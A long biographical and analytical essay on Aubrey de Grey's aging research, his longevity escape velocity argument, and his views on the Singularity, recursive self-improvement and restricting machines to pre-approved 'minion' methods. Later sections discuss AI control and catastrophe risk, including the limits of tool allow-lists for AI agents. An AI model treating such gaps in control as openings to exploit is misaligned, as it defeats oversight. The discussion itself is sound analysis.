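# Aubrey de Grey on AI, the Singularity and the Defeat of Aging

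## From AI research to aging research, and the Singularity Institute

Aubrey de Grey (born 1963) is an English biomedical gerontologist, a researcher who seeks medical treatments for aging. He thinks medicine could one day stop people from dying of age-related causes, and he has spent more than twenty years leading charities that fund research toward this goal. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge and worked in artificial intelligence before moving into biology in the 1990s. He later advised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit concerned about machines smarter than people at a time when most computer scientists thought the matter too remote to worry about. Because of this background, he has a long record of statements on AI as well as aging.

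### A programmer who changed fields

Around 2025, de Grey told the podcaster Tim Doyle, in *The Scientist Who Plans To End Aging Forever*, that he had decided at eight or nine to work on the world's most important problems. He started programming at 15, found he was good at it, and settled on what he calls the problem of work, which is that people spend much of their lives on things they would not do unless someone paid them. He saw more automation as the remedy, so he went into AI research.

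After graduating in 1985 he joined Sinclair Research, the British home-computer company, as an AI researcher and software engineer. A year later he and a colleague, Aaron Turner, founded Man-Made Minions to develop a formal program verifier, software that proves mathematically that another program meets its specification. (De Grey used the word "minion" again in 2015, for a machine that chooses only among methods specified in advance.) His practical experience of AI therefore dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, long before the large neural networks behind today's systems.

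All this time he regarded aging as a far bigger problem than work, but he left it alone because he assumed that biologists were dealing with it. In the early 1990s he found out that they were not. He told the biotech executive Yuri Deigin, in *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, that hardly any biologists were working on aging and that those few were making little progress. He told Big Think that he decided to switch at 29 or 30, though he dates the full change of field to about 1995.

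He had dropped biology at school at 15, so he taught himself from books and papers and paid his own way to conferences. He supported himself with a job at Cambridge, running the software for a fruit-fly gene database. In 2000, according to the online science magazine Edge, Cambridge gave him a PhD in biology for work on the role of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, in aging. He earned it with a book published in 1999 rather than as a research student.

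De Grey presents his late start in aging research as an advantage. He told Doyle that people who switch fields arrive without the new field's conventional wisdom, and that physicists founded molecular biology. The example is good but proves little, since nobody counts the outsiders who changed fields and got nowhere. He made a more specific and more believable point to Deigin, that people trained in computing, mathematics or engineering readily see aging as an engineering problem, and that most of his supporters come from those backgrounds. The same people were also filling the audiences for talks about superintelligent machines.

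### Damage repair and three foundations

De Grey defines aging as the lifelong build-up of damage from the body's normal operation, which ends in ill health. In a talk at the Humanity+ Summit in late 2009, he described a chain in which metabolism causes damage and damage causes disease. Geriatric medicine treats the diseases, but becomes less effective as the underlying damage accumulates. Traditional gerontology tries to adjust metabolism so that it does less damage, but biologists understand metabolism too poorly to do that without causing harm. In the summer of 2000, de Grey thought of a different approach, damage repair, which leaves metabolism alone and periodically removes or fixes the damage before there is enough of it to cause disease. Careful owners keep hundred-year-old cars running this way, although the cars were built to last perhaps ten years. His plan, Strategies for Engineered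 Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage into seven categories and gives each a general type of repair. For example, doctors would supply stem cells where the body does not replace dead cells, and add bacterial enzymes to break down waste that builds up inside cells.

Many biologists disliked the plan. In 2005 a group of 28 scientists objected in the journal EMBO Reports that none of de Grey's hypotheses had extended the life of any organism. In about 2018 de Grey told Deigin that he had won the scientific argument. He pointed to his advisory board of thirty eminent scientists and to "The Hallmarks of Aging", a much-cited 2013 review that in his view says almost exactly what he had said eleven years earlier. This evidence suggests that sorting aging into types of damage has become respectable, but it doesn't answer the 2005 objection about results.

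He has led three nonprofits to pursue those results. The Methuselah Foundation, which he co-founded in 2003, offered prizes for extending the lives of mice and funded research. In 2009 the research moved to the new SENS Foundation (called the SENS Research Foundation from 2013), with de Grey as chief science officer. It focused on the hardest and most neglected categories of damage, and passed projects to start-ups once investors would take them on. In 2021 its board removed him after a report that he had allegedly tried to interfere with an investigation into sexual harassment allegations against him.

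The third, the LEV Foundation, dates from 2022. Its initials stand for longevity escape velocity, the minimum rate at which repair therapies must improve so that people who receive them do not grow biologically older. In about 2024, de Grey told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that the two earlier organisations had developed repairs one at a time, whereas this one tries several in the same animals. Its first study cost about $3.5 million and combined four treatments in ordinary mice aged 18 months, which have about a year left to live. One treatment was rapamycin, a drug that imitates the effects of eating less and does not repair damage. The other three were different kinds of repair.

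The repairs added to the effect of rapamycin in male mice but not in females. De Grey later told Doyle that the combination had failed to exceed a limit of about four extra months of life, a gain that researchers have been getting for half a century by underfeeding mice. He concluded that the mice needed more treatments at once, and planned a study with eight. He may be right, but repair is supposed to extend life much more than underfeeding does, and in this study it did not.

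### What the Singularity Institute was for

The Singularity Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a press release, the Singularity Institute (2009) called itself a nonprofit for studying the benefits and risks of advanced technologies. That description is broader than its main work, which was studying how to build a very powerful AI that would not be a disaster.

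De Grey gave his own explanation of the Singularity Institute in a talk that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007). IEET says he gave it at the Singularity Institute's first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, but this is probably a mistake. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, which lists each year's talks, does not include him under 2006, and the April 2006 announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, does not name him among the noted speakers. More likely he recorded the talk for the Singularity Institute on another occasion. The 2006 date comes from the same doubtful label, so the talk can be firmly dated only to September 2007 or earlier, because the transcript came out that month.

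Four terms run through the talk and through everything he has said on AI since:

- *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in every kind of thinking.
- *Recursive self-improvement* is an AI improving the methods by which it thinks, so that each version is better at making the next.
- The *Singularity* is a predicted point at which technological progress, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows.
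- *Friendly AI* is the Institute's term for a self-improving AI that reliably stays good for people.

De Grey distinguished the Singularity from superintelligence, though people often treat them as the same thing, and called the connection between them "a bit of a coincidence". He reasoned that nobody knows how to build a smarter-than-human machine directly, so those who have thought about it expect to get there only through recursive self-improvement. A machine that could improve itself would gain ability far faster than anything before it (a "hard take-off"), and the Singularity would follow very quickly. He thought that human brains and culture would eventually bring about a Singularity without such a machine, but more slowly.

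Friendly AI is hard to make reliably friendly because a machine that is free to rewrite itself might also rewrite whatever made it care about people. De Grey said that friendliness is easy enough to define by its outcome: the machines do not kill everybody, and they protect us from things that might. But somebody has to turn that intuition into a description exact enough for an algorithm, which is why, he said, much of the Institute's work was philosophy and not computing. He did not know whether such a description was possible.

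### His work as an adviser

De Grey gave three reasons for advising the Institute. He said that technologies meant to transform the human condition have a lot in common, psychologically and philosophically as well as technically. He had also worked in AI research about twenty years earlier. Finally, he said that the social changes these technologies would bring overlap.

De Grey had thought most about the social changes. He expected "pandemonium" once people widely anticipated treatments for aging, well before the treatments were available, and he wanted society to plan for it. He saw the Singularity Institute as doing similar planning for self-improving machines, and thought its main value was in protecting people from AI that others had built carelessly.

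Besides giving technical advice, de Grey could help the Institute with publicity. He was already a well-known scientist with long experience of the press, and in IEET's transcript he explains that the Institute needed advice on getting good exposure. He could also speak about how AI and aging research affect each other, since intelligent machines might speed up the development of medicines that extend life. Although his early career in AI gave him a reason to join the discussion, he said he was "definitely not a cutting edge artificial intelligence researcher" any more. He also said he did not feel qualified to judge the dates that the Institute or the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave for the Singularity, though in the same talk he was willing to put odds on the defeat of aging.

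How long he stayed an adviser is less certain. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's April 2011 repost of Wikipedia's article on the organisation, still listed him on the advisory board, alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the investor Peter Thiel. A copied encyclopedia entry is weak evidence, but if it was up to date, he held the role for at least three and a half years, and probably nearer five.

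### In public with the Institute's circle

In December 2008 de Grey recorded a conversation for the website Bloggingheads.tv with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and the originator of its work on Friendly AI. It was an interview rather than a debate about AI, and de Grey did most of the talking. Yudkowsky explained that the site had wanted someone to interview de Grey about aging research, and that the job was a little awkward because the two of them already agreed about most things.

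The programme of de Grey's conversation with Yudkowsky, in *Frontiers of Gerontology*, shows how they used the hour. They spent about 38 minutes on the biology of aging, covering what it does to the body and whether it is an evolutionary adaptation. The rest covered whether it would be awful if nobody died, why so few old people take an interest in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), and Yudkowsky's horror of aging. No segment was about AI. The conversation is good evidence that the two men were allies on aging, but it shows very little about what de Grey thought of Yudkowsky's views on AI.

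In October 2009, de Grey spoke to the Institute's audience at the Singularity Summit in New York. The Institute's president, Michael Vassar, told Forbes (2009) that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given the Institute more than $100,000. He, Yudkowsky and de Grey all spoke on the second day, and each had a different worry.

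Thiel feared that progress would stall. He asked the audience to choose the greatest of seven threats to humanity, which included nuclear weapons, unfriendly robots and a Singularity that does not come soon enough. *Singularity Summit Coverage* (Notaro, 2009) reports that when someone asked what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, Thiel replied that he was more concerned about not getting them at all. He also pointed out that median wages in the United States had been flat since 1973, which he took as a sign that technology was no longer raising productivity much.

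Yudkowsky talked about cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judging evidence and risk, and used psychological studies to argue that intelligent people are not reliably rational. De Grey compared the Singularity with the "Methuselarity", a word his friend coined for the moment when medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, and suggested that the Methuselarity would be the bigger change. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, thought de Grey was trying to provoke the audience and that few people reacted.

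Later that day the three of them sat on a panel called "Changing the world", moderated by Vassar. The most detailed account comes from a blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of the movement. The blogger plainly disliked Yudkowsky and was charmed by Thiel, so the descriptions of tone deserve some caution. Vassar first asked when each man had realised that he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since his youth, and that joining the Singularity's supporters seemed natural once he had heard of it. Yudkowsky said that after he saw there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. De Grey said he had wanted to be a great pianist as a boy, until he realised that all that practice would only add one more pianist to the many the world already had.

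Vassar then asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality, and added that people should do what needs doing, whatever their talents or wishes. Thiel said he would study competition, which he thought could be very good but could also crush people. He was glad in hindsight that computers had overtaken humans at chess, because it had stopped him from straining to be a champion. De Grey said he would work on other existential risks besides aging. An existential risk usually means a threat to humanity's survival, and aging does not obviously fit, because it kills individuals while the species survives. If the blogger reported the phrase accurately, de Grey was classing aging with the dangers the Institute existed to prevent.

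De Grey and Thiel's only real disagreement was about how to persuade people. De Grey recommended embarrassing people who defend aging, so that they see how wrong they are. Thiel thought this was a poor approach. He said that people differ widely in culture and values and may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs, so he preferred to try hard to explain himself.

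## The Methuselarity compared with the Singularity

At the 2009 Summit, de Grey claimed that the Methuselarity would be a bigger change than the Singularity. That claim depends on his argument for longevity escape velocity (LEV). In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), a chapter from his book *Ending Aging*, he wrote that colleagues in aging research greeted this argument with "blank incomprehension", although he could usually persuade them about the individual repairs.

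### How repair buys time

He gave Doyle the example of a 60-year-old whose treatment repairs enough damage to make her biologically 40, so she has about 20 years before she is biologically 60 again. By then she is chronologically 80, and her damage is harder to repair, because the first treatments removed the easy kinds and left the difficult ones to build up. But researchers have had those 20 years to work on them. If they have learned enough to make her biologically 40 again, she gets another 20 years, and so on for as long as treatments keep improving at LEV or faster.

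If treatments did not improve, each one would rejuvenate her less than the last. At 60 she has 60 years' worth of both the damage that is easy to repair and the damage that is hard to repair. When she comes back at 80, she has only 20 years' worth of the easy kind but 80 of the hard kind, so the original treatment might make her ten years younger instead of 20. De Grey thought the first treatments would add only 30 to 50 years to life if nobody improved on them.

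For the same reason, he thought LEV plausible for people but implausible for mice. If researchers triple the one year that a two-year-old mouse has left, they have two years to find something better before it again has only one year left. He thought the progress they could make in that time "might as well be considered zero".

*Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey's first thorough account of the idea, explains it through death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly level as she got older. De Grey compared aging to falling off a cliff with a jet engine. A little thrust only delays the landing, but enough thrust carries the faller upwards. If the 10% annual fall in risk went on indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be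 only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

### Why the required rate falls

A much cruder model than de Grey's own shows why the task gets easier. Suppose damage grows by one unit a year and illness begins at 80 units, so an untreated person falls ill at 80. Regular treatment completely removes the kinds of damage that doctors can repair, which make up a fraction *f* of the total. The rest builds up at 1 − *f* units a year, so illness begins at age 80/(1 − *f*).

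| Share of damage repaired (*f*) | Share left unrepaired | Age when illness begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 160 |
| 75% | 25% | 320 |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 640 |

Each time the share of damage left unrepaired is halved, the age by which patients need the next halving doubles. They need the first by age 80, the second by 160 and the third by 320, so from the Methuselarity onward, researchers could take longer over each step and still keep up.

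De Grey's example fits the formula. Making a 60-year-old biologically 40 means repairing a third of her damage. If *f* stayed at one third, illness would begin at age 120 instead of 80, and this 40-year delay is in the middle of his range of 30 to 50 years.

De Grey's own estimate of the required rate is stricter. He worked it out with a programmer, Chris Phoenix, and said the unrepairable damage would have to halve about every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that. Phoenix and de Grey (2007), in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, concluded that a plausible rate of progress would be enough once treatments passed a threshold of efficacy. The simulation can show what rate researchers need, but de Grey admits that predicting they will achieve it is a judgement about the history of technology.

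The illustration's main omission is that a single untreated kind of damage can kill. If treatment removed 87.5% of all damage but left a kind that is fatal at 110, the patient would die at 110, not 640. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (June 2026) models the removal of every hallmark of aging except somatic mutations, the changes in DNA that cells pick up during life, and finds that median lifespan still reaches only 146 to 194 years. The model assumes no organ or tissue transplants and no treatment that slows the mutations, so it estimates the effect of leaving this one kind of damage untreated and does not rule out longer lives if doctors could treat it.

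The illustration also has damage growing at a constant rate. *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age* (Bega and Hadany, 2026) describes a growing understanding among scientists that this rate rises throughout life. De Grey argues that it rises only because existing damage weakens the body's repair systems, so removing the damage would restore the youthful rate. If anything else contributes to the acceleration, the deadlines come sooner.

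Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, objected to this whole way of thinking in *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (Amor Mundi, 2008). He argued that a rise in average life expectancy does not guarantee any particular person a longer life, and that people who describe the body as a repairable machine assume, without showing, that someone can do the repairs. The first objection does not apply to de Grey's version of LEV, which is about individuals who get the latest treatments. The second is stronger, and de Grey had partly conceded it a year earlier by acknowledging that his comparison with vintage cars shows only that complete maintenance is possible in principle, not that anyone can foresee it.

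### Which would change more

De Grey compared the two ideas in a 2009 essay, "The Singularity and the Methuselarity". He says in the abstract, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity*, that various commentators had noticed how much his prediction resembled those of Kurzweil and other writers on the Singularity. Both are thresholds in a long run of improvements in which each advance helps to bring about the next. People also find both hard to grasp. De Grey told an interviewer that year, in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*, that people have "quite extraordinary difficulty thinking about non-linear change".

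The Singularity requires technology to improve faster and faster, whereas after the Methuselarity, treatments can improve more and more slowly and people will still not die of aging. De Grey therefore told h+ that LEV was "far LESS speculative" than adding 30 years of healthy life, and was mystified that people found it more ridiculous. But LEV only starts once somebody has added roughly those 30 years, so it cannot be more likely than adding them. The more defensible claim is that LEV is likely once the first treatments exist.

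He also argued in the essay that the Methuselarity would change human experience more than the Singularity would. Computers already do most of their work out of sight, and he thought that much more powerful ones would only become less noticeable, whereas an end to aging would alter everyone's life. Earlier, in the talk that IEET published in 2007, he had called LEV "a rather less dramatic phenomenon" than the Singularity, though he may have meant only the pace of progress.

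Vinge (1993) had already taken the opposing view in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Such machines would hardly be in the background. They could take over most paid work, hold power themselves or give it to whoever controlled them, and decide whether people survived. De Grey accepted the last danger in the talk, where he said that an unfriendly self-improving machine might get rid of humanity quickly, though he has also doubted that such machines are possible. His ranking therefore depends on superintelligence staying friendly and doing what people want. If it does, the ranking has some force, because a person whose machines do everything for her still grows old and dies.

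Developments since then count against his picture of the computer in the background. By late 2026, people talk to AI systems in ordinary language and give them whole pieces of work, so they notice these systems much more than they noticed the computers of 2009. In an early 2026 interview, CBN's *The Architect of Longevity*, de Grey himself said that automation and "the end of full employment" would make pensions very different within 20 years, whatever happened to aging. None of this settles whether the Singularity or the Methuselarity would matter more, since neither has happened.

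### Progress and motivation

De Grey also thought that people might not want the Singularity enough to bring it about. In the talk, as IEET transcribed it, he said that accelerating progress depends on continued public enthusiasm and money, and that Kurzweil took both for granted in his forecasts. After the Wright brothers, engineers went on to develop transatlantic flight, jetliners and supersonic airliners, but not flying cars. Americans went to the moon in the 1960s out of national pride, but no comparable motive sent anyone to Mars in the 1980s. "We can't be bothered, basically," he said. He thought that when laboratory results made people take life extension or AI seriously, enthusiasm might snowball, as it did for the internet, or people might decide that the whole thing was a bad idea.

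Flying cars are also expensive, noisy and dangerous, so indifference is at best part of the explanation. In the same talk, de Grey argued that AI would not need a public effort like the moon landings, because algorithms come out of people's heads and run on fairly cheap hardware. If so, AI might avoid the problem altogether. He was wrong about the cost, since today's AI needs huge data centres, but companies paid for them in the hope of profit.

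That outcome fits the broader form of the argument in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), de Grey's answer to Edge's question about what would change everything. He listed personal greed, along with national pride and humanitarian concern, among the motives that drive progress, and wrote that a lack of motivation was unlikely to hold back the fight against aging. So far, lack of motivation has held back aging research more than AI. Investors have put billions into longevity companies, but de Grey told Doyle that they still avoid the hardest kinds of repair. He would reply that the public has not yet seen a result in mice impressive enough to change its mind.

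The Edge essay covers three technologies: self-improving software, machines that build copies of themselves with every atom in place, and regenerative medicine. De Grey thought all three would probably arrive within a few decades and that each would speed up the others. Superintelligent computers would direct the other two technologies and protect people from asteroids and nearby supernovae. He gave these computers a much smaller role when he compared the Singularity with the Methuselarity.

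De Grey then predicted that progress would slow down. Every technology would reach the point aviation had reached, where people would rather enjoy what they have than make it more sophisticated. Advances would come fitfully and more and more slowly, and humanity would be in "a state of complete satisfaction with its condition". Such a slowdown would end a Singularity, but the Methuselarity could survive it, because the rate of improvement that people need to stay young is falling too. The prediction is weak because it assumes that everybody's wants run out at roughly the same time. Companies and countries compete even when most of their members are comfortable, and a rival's progress gives them a reason to keep going.

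### When he expects it

De Grey has been giving odds and dates for about twenty years. His latest estimate is from about August 2026, when he told the podcaster Peter McCormack that there was a 50/50 chance of LEV within 12 to 15 years.

| When | What he forecast | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Effective human treatments probably at least 25 years away | 2029 or later | de Grey |
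| About 2006 | 50% chance of LEV within 25 to 30 years, given good funding for ten | 2031–2036 | IEET |
| About 2024 | LEV within 12 to 15 years | 2036–2039 | Jacobsen |
| Early 2026 | At least 50% chance of LEV by 2040 | 2040 or earlier | CBN |
| About August 2026 | 50% chance of LEV within 12 to 15 years | 2038–2041 | McCormack |

From 2006 to 2026 his even-odds date slipped by about six years. That is a respectable record, since a date that is always 25 years away would have slipped by 20. The wait also got shorter in his other estimates. He gave 20 to 25 years in Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, and according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference* he moved from 20 years to 18 because of growing evidence that the different kinds of damage affect one another. Since about 2024, however, the wait has stayed at 12 to 15 years, so the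 predicted date has moved later. The 2006 forecast also depended on good funding, so he can attribute the delay to a lack of money, which is hard to disprove.

He has always added that it could take far longer. In 2004 and again in the talk, he said that it might take 100 years, and he told Jacobsen that there was at least a 10% chance of this because researchers may hit unforeseen obstacles. The example of aviation supports this warning better than the dates. In the Edge essay, de Grey called fundamental breakthroughs unpredictable and the refinements that follow them "remarkably predictable". The breakthrough here would be treatments that give middle-aged people decades of extra health. These do not exist yet, so by his own rule nobody can say when LEV will arrive. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reported Kurzweil's bolder prediction of LEV by 2032 and found scientists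 "far from convinced".

Trends in life expectancy show no sign that LEV is approaching. In 2009 Fight Aging! estimated that life expectancy was rising by about one year every five years, a fifth of the rate LEV requires. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, puts the rise at a couple of months a year, which is about the same or slightly less. In the CBN interview, de Grey agreed that the longest lives medicine can now offer are "hardly increasing at all", but he called this the wrong measure. He expects little gain until most of the treatments are in place, because untreated damage will keep killing people, so he prefers to track how fast researchers develop each treatment. This follows from his theory, but it also means that we cannot tell from human lifespans whether he is right until most of the work is done.

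## What he has said about superintelligence and its dangers

When de Grey ranked the Methuselarity above the Singularity in 2009, he assumed that superintelligent machines would not harm people. He had sounded more worried a few years earlier. By 2015 he suspected that the machines he had worried about were mathematically impossible.

### From the early talk to 2012

In the talk usually dated to 2006, which IEET published the following year, de Grey said that the "real big deal" about the Singularity was its negative side. He warned that a machine that improved itself might quickly become extraordinarily intelligent and decide that people were not very important. He allowed that an objective observer might not mind this, "but we are not objective". The Singularity Institute wanted to build Friendly AI before somebody else accidentally built an unfriendly one. De Grey thought the plan was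 worth trying, although he did not know whether it could work.

He was also unsure that the Singularity would be good. Progress at the speed of human brains "may end up being the best way to go", he said, because faster progress might be too fast. This view is hard to reconcile with a race to build Friendly AI. De Grey answered that the Institute needed speed only for defence, to get there before a careless builder did. But he also said that a self-improving machine would bring about the Singularity "in next to no time", so if the Institute won the race, it would end the slower progress he thought might be best. He hoped that people might stop to think in time, as he said they arguably should have done before they invented nuclear weapons.

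De Grey was calmer in his 2009 Edge essay, where he wrote that self-improving software, self-copying machines and regenerative medicine were unlikely to wipe everybody out. He said he disagreed on this with the British astronomer Martin Rees, who had given civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but he gave no reason. Since he was judging the three technologies together, it is hard to tell how far his view of AI had changed. Later that year he told h+ magazine, in the interview that Fight Aging! reprinted, that he "strongly" supported research into computers much smarter than people, because they might hasten the defeat of aging. In *Living to 1000*, an interview from about 2012 with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he said much the same, on the condition that somebody did AI right. He added that he had never been convinced that losing all humans at once was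 much worse than losing 150,000 a day.

### Can a program write a better program?

For its 2015 question, Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In his answer, *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?*, de Grey (2015) ranked the need to work as humanity's second-worst problem. He wrote that the ultimate goal of AI was to hand this burden to robots with enough common sense to need little supervision. That ambition had taken him into AI research thirty years before, and he now argued that the field should not aim higher.

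He knew the usual worry that a self-improving machine might drift towards goals that people dislike, and he thought researchers had made "precious little progress" in preventing it. But he doubted that recursive self-improvement was the right goal mainly because he suspected nobody could achieve it. He distinguished it from *iterative* self-improvement, in which a machine adds to the things it can do. A recursively self-improving machine also changes the algorithms it uses to decide what to do.

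He argues by analogy with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can do this correctly for every program and input. If someone had such a checker, she could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the checker predicted that the program would finish, and stop otherwise. When given its own text, the contrary program would do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong.

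De Grey suspected that there was a similar, undiscovered theorem about improvement. There might be some measure of complexity by which a program can only write programs simpler than itself. In that case, no program could write a better version of itself.

The analogy gives his argument little support. Turing ruled out a single checker that works for every program, but people often prove that particular programs finish. De Grey's first company set out to build a program verifier. The same theorem limits verifiers, but they are useful anyway because nobody needs one to handle every possible program. Similarly, a self-improving machine would need to find only some of the possible improvements and confirm by proof or testing that they work.

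Optimising compilers are a modest example of how a program can improve itself and then stop improving after one round. A compiler of this kind translates the code that people write into fast machine code, and it is itself a program that somebody wrote. Running it on its own source code produces a compiler that does the same job faster. Doing this again gains nothing, because the fast compiler produces exactly the same code as the slow one did.

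There is more to be said for de Grey's idea about simplicity. Since the 1960s mathematicians have measured the complexity of a text, K, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that a program *p* takes an input *x* and writes a new program *y*. Then

K(*y*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a fixed constant. The reason is that "run *p* on *x*" is already a way of printing *y*, so the shortest way cannot be much longer than that. A machine with no outside information therefore can't write a successor much more complex than itself, which is close to what de Grey was looking for.

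But complexity is a poor guide to ability. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as complex as a text of its length can be, and it does nothing. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than the best conventional chess program. By the measure above, the trained network was hardly more complex than the training program plus the random numbers it had used, yet it played far better than the untrained network. De Grey could reply that AlphaZero's learning algorithm never changed, so its improvement was only iterative. That is true, but the inequality also applies to iterative improvement, and it did not prevent AlphaZero's.

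He also called the missing measure one of "depth", a name the physicist Charles Bennett had given to a measure he published in 1988. Roughly, an object's depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. Bennett showed that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, though a long computation can. If ability depended on depth, a self-improving machine might have to improve slowly, but it could still improve.

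Whether machines can improve themselves matters less than how quickly the gains shrink. If the first rewrite adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. If each rewrite instead adds 10% more than the last, there is no limit. We can't determine from Turing's theorem or the inequality which of these is nearer the truth, and a limit would be comforting only if it lay below the level at which machines become dangerous. De Grey wrote that his argument was not "anywhere near iron-clad enough to give true reassurance", and regretted that, as far as he knew, nobody was really looking for such a measure or trying to prove that none exists.

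### Running out of things to learn

The inequality has a term for outside information, and de Grey saw that this left a way around his conjecture, since a machine could learn from the world how to improve itself. He argued in response that outside information gives only iterative improvement. He also claimed that the process would stop by itself, because machines as smart as humanity "won't have any new information to learn".

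He gave no argument for the claim about iterative improvement, and it seems wrong. A machine can learn about algorithms as well as about anything else. It might read research on machine learning, or try two training methods and see which works better. If it then changes how it learns, that is recursive self-improvement by his own definition.

The claim about running out of information is even harder to accept, because humanity has not run out of things to learn at its own level of intelligence. De Grey's foundations exist to fund experiments whose results nobody knows. In about 2010 he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that an AI as capable as a great scientist would need experiments "to find things out that nobody knows yet" (*A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI*, Fight Aging!).

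Perhaps he meant something narrower, that machines learn how to think from people and have no one left to learn from once they catch up. This would limit them wherever only a person can judge whether an answer is good. It would limit them much less in chess, where the rules decide who has won, or in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

A test came from mathematics in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. There are 2^*n* settings to try. According to a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best possible method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI had refuted the conjecture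 with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

Nobody could have taught the machine this result, because nobody knew it and most experts would have bet against it. At least in mathematics, a machine can keep learning after it reaches the edge of what people know. The program also wrote an algorithm that is better, for large enough problems, than any that people had written. This was not recursive self-improvement, because Claude found a new way to solve a logic problem but did not change the way it thinks, and people had designed and trained the model. One discovery also can't show whether later ones will be easier or harder.

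In the early talk, de Grey said that people would reach smarter-than-human machines only through recursive self-improvement, so a proof that it was impossible would have removed the danger. But companies have since made AI much more capable without a machine rewriting its own mind. They have trained larger networks and improved their methods, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Even if his conjecture is true, it no longer offers much protection.

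MIRI, which he advised, has since become far more pessimistic. In the 2000s it hoped to build smarter-than-human AI safely itself, but in *The Problem* (2024) its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops such AI this decade. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less certain. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), he said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thought that the AI companies' plans for controlling it might work, but that there was no compelling evidence that they would.

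### Minions

In the 2015 essay, de Grey proposed building only what he called minions. A minion has common sense, which he defined as the ability to pick a nearly optimal way of reaching a given goal despite very incomplete information. It chooses from a set of methods that its designers have fixed in advance, though they can describe a family of methods with adjustable settings instead of listing every action. A cleaning robot of this kind could choose the order of the rooms and the speed of its brushes, but it could not decide to rearrange the furniture to leave less floor to clean. De Grey used the word "thinking" only for searching for methods outside the set, which a minion never does.

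His example is a job that several machines would finish sooner than one. A minion might in some sense "know" that it would do well to build a copy of itself first, but it would not consider doing so unless its designers had put copying on the list of permitted methods. Because everything not on the list is forbidden, this rules out even dangerous methods that the designers never thought of. De Grey claimed that this could safely eliminate "method creep". It would also prevent recursive self-improvement, if that turned out to be possible after all.

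Computer security engineers use the same principle when they let a machine run only approved programs. It works well if each approved item is narrow. Even then, ten permitted actions give 10^20 different sequences of twenty steps, too many for any designer to check for trouble. Broader permissions remove most of the protection. An AI agent of late 2026 often works from a short list of tools, as a minion would, which might let it edit a file, open a web page and run a command. But an agent that can run any command can write and run a new program, so the list allows nearly everything that its computer and access rights do.

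Many of these agents also hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, which is de Grey's example. This doesn't break his rule, because their builders put copying on the list. His scheme is only as safe as the list, and companies have had good commercial reasons to make it long. Much of the work people want to hand over, such as repairing an unfamiliar program or planning a research project, consists of finding a method that nobody specified. Minions would suit repetitive jobs much better. De Grey did not say how much of the problem of work they could solve, which is an important omission because solving it was his reason for wanting them.

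### What people would owe a thinking machine

De Grey gave a second reason for stopping at minions, and he said he was "absolutely" worried about this one. A machine that is creative in technology, art or anything else blurs the distinction between people and machines, and people would then have to decide what rights it has.

He thought they could not do this even in principle. People base moral judgements on agreed norms, which they reach by asking what they would want for themselves. They are already very unsure what rights animals have. A thinking machine would differ from people far more than animals differ from one another, so we would learn nothing by asking what we would want in its place. His example was the right to reproduce when resources are limited. Among people, compromises based on economic incentives seem to work adequately, but he could not see what compromise would work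 for a "species" that can reproduce almost without limit.

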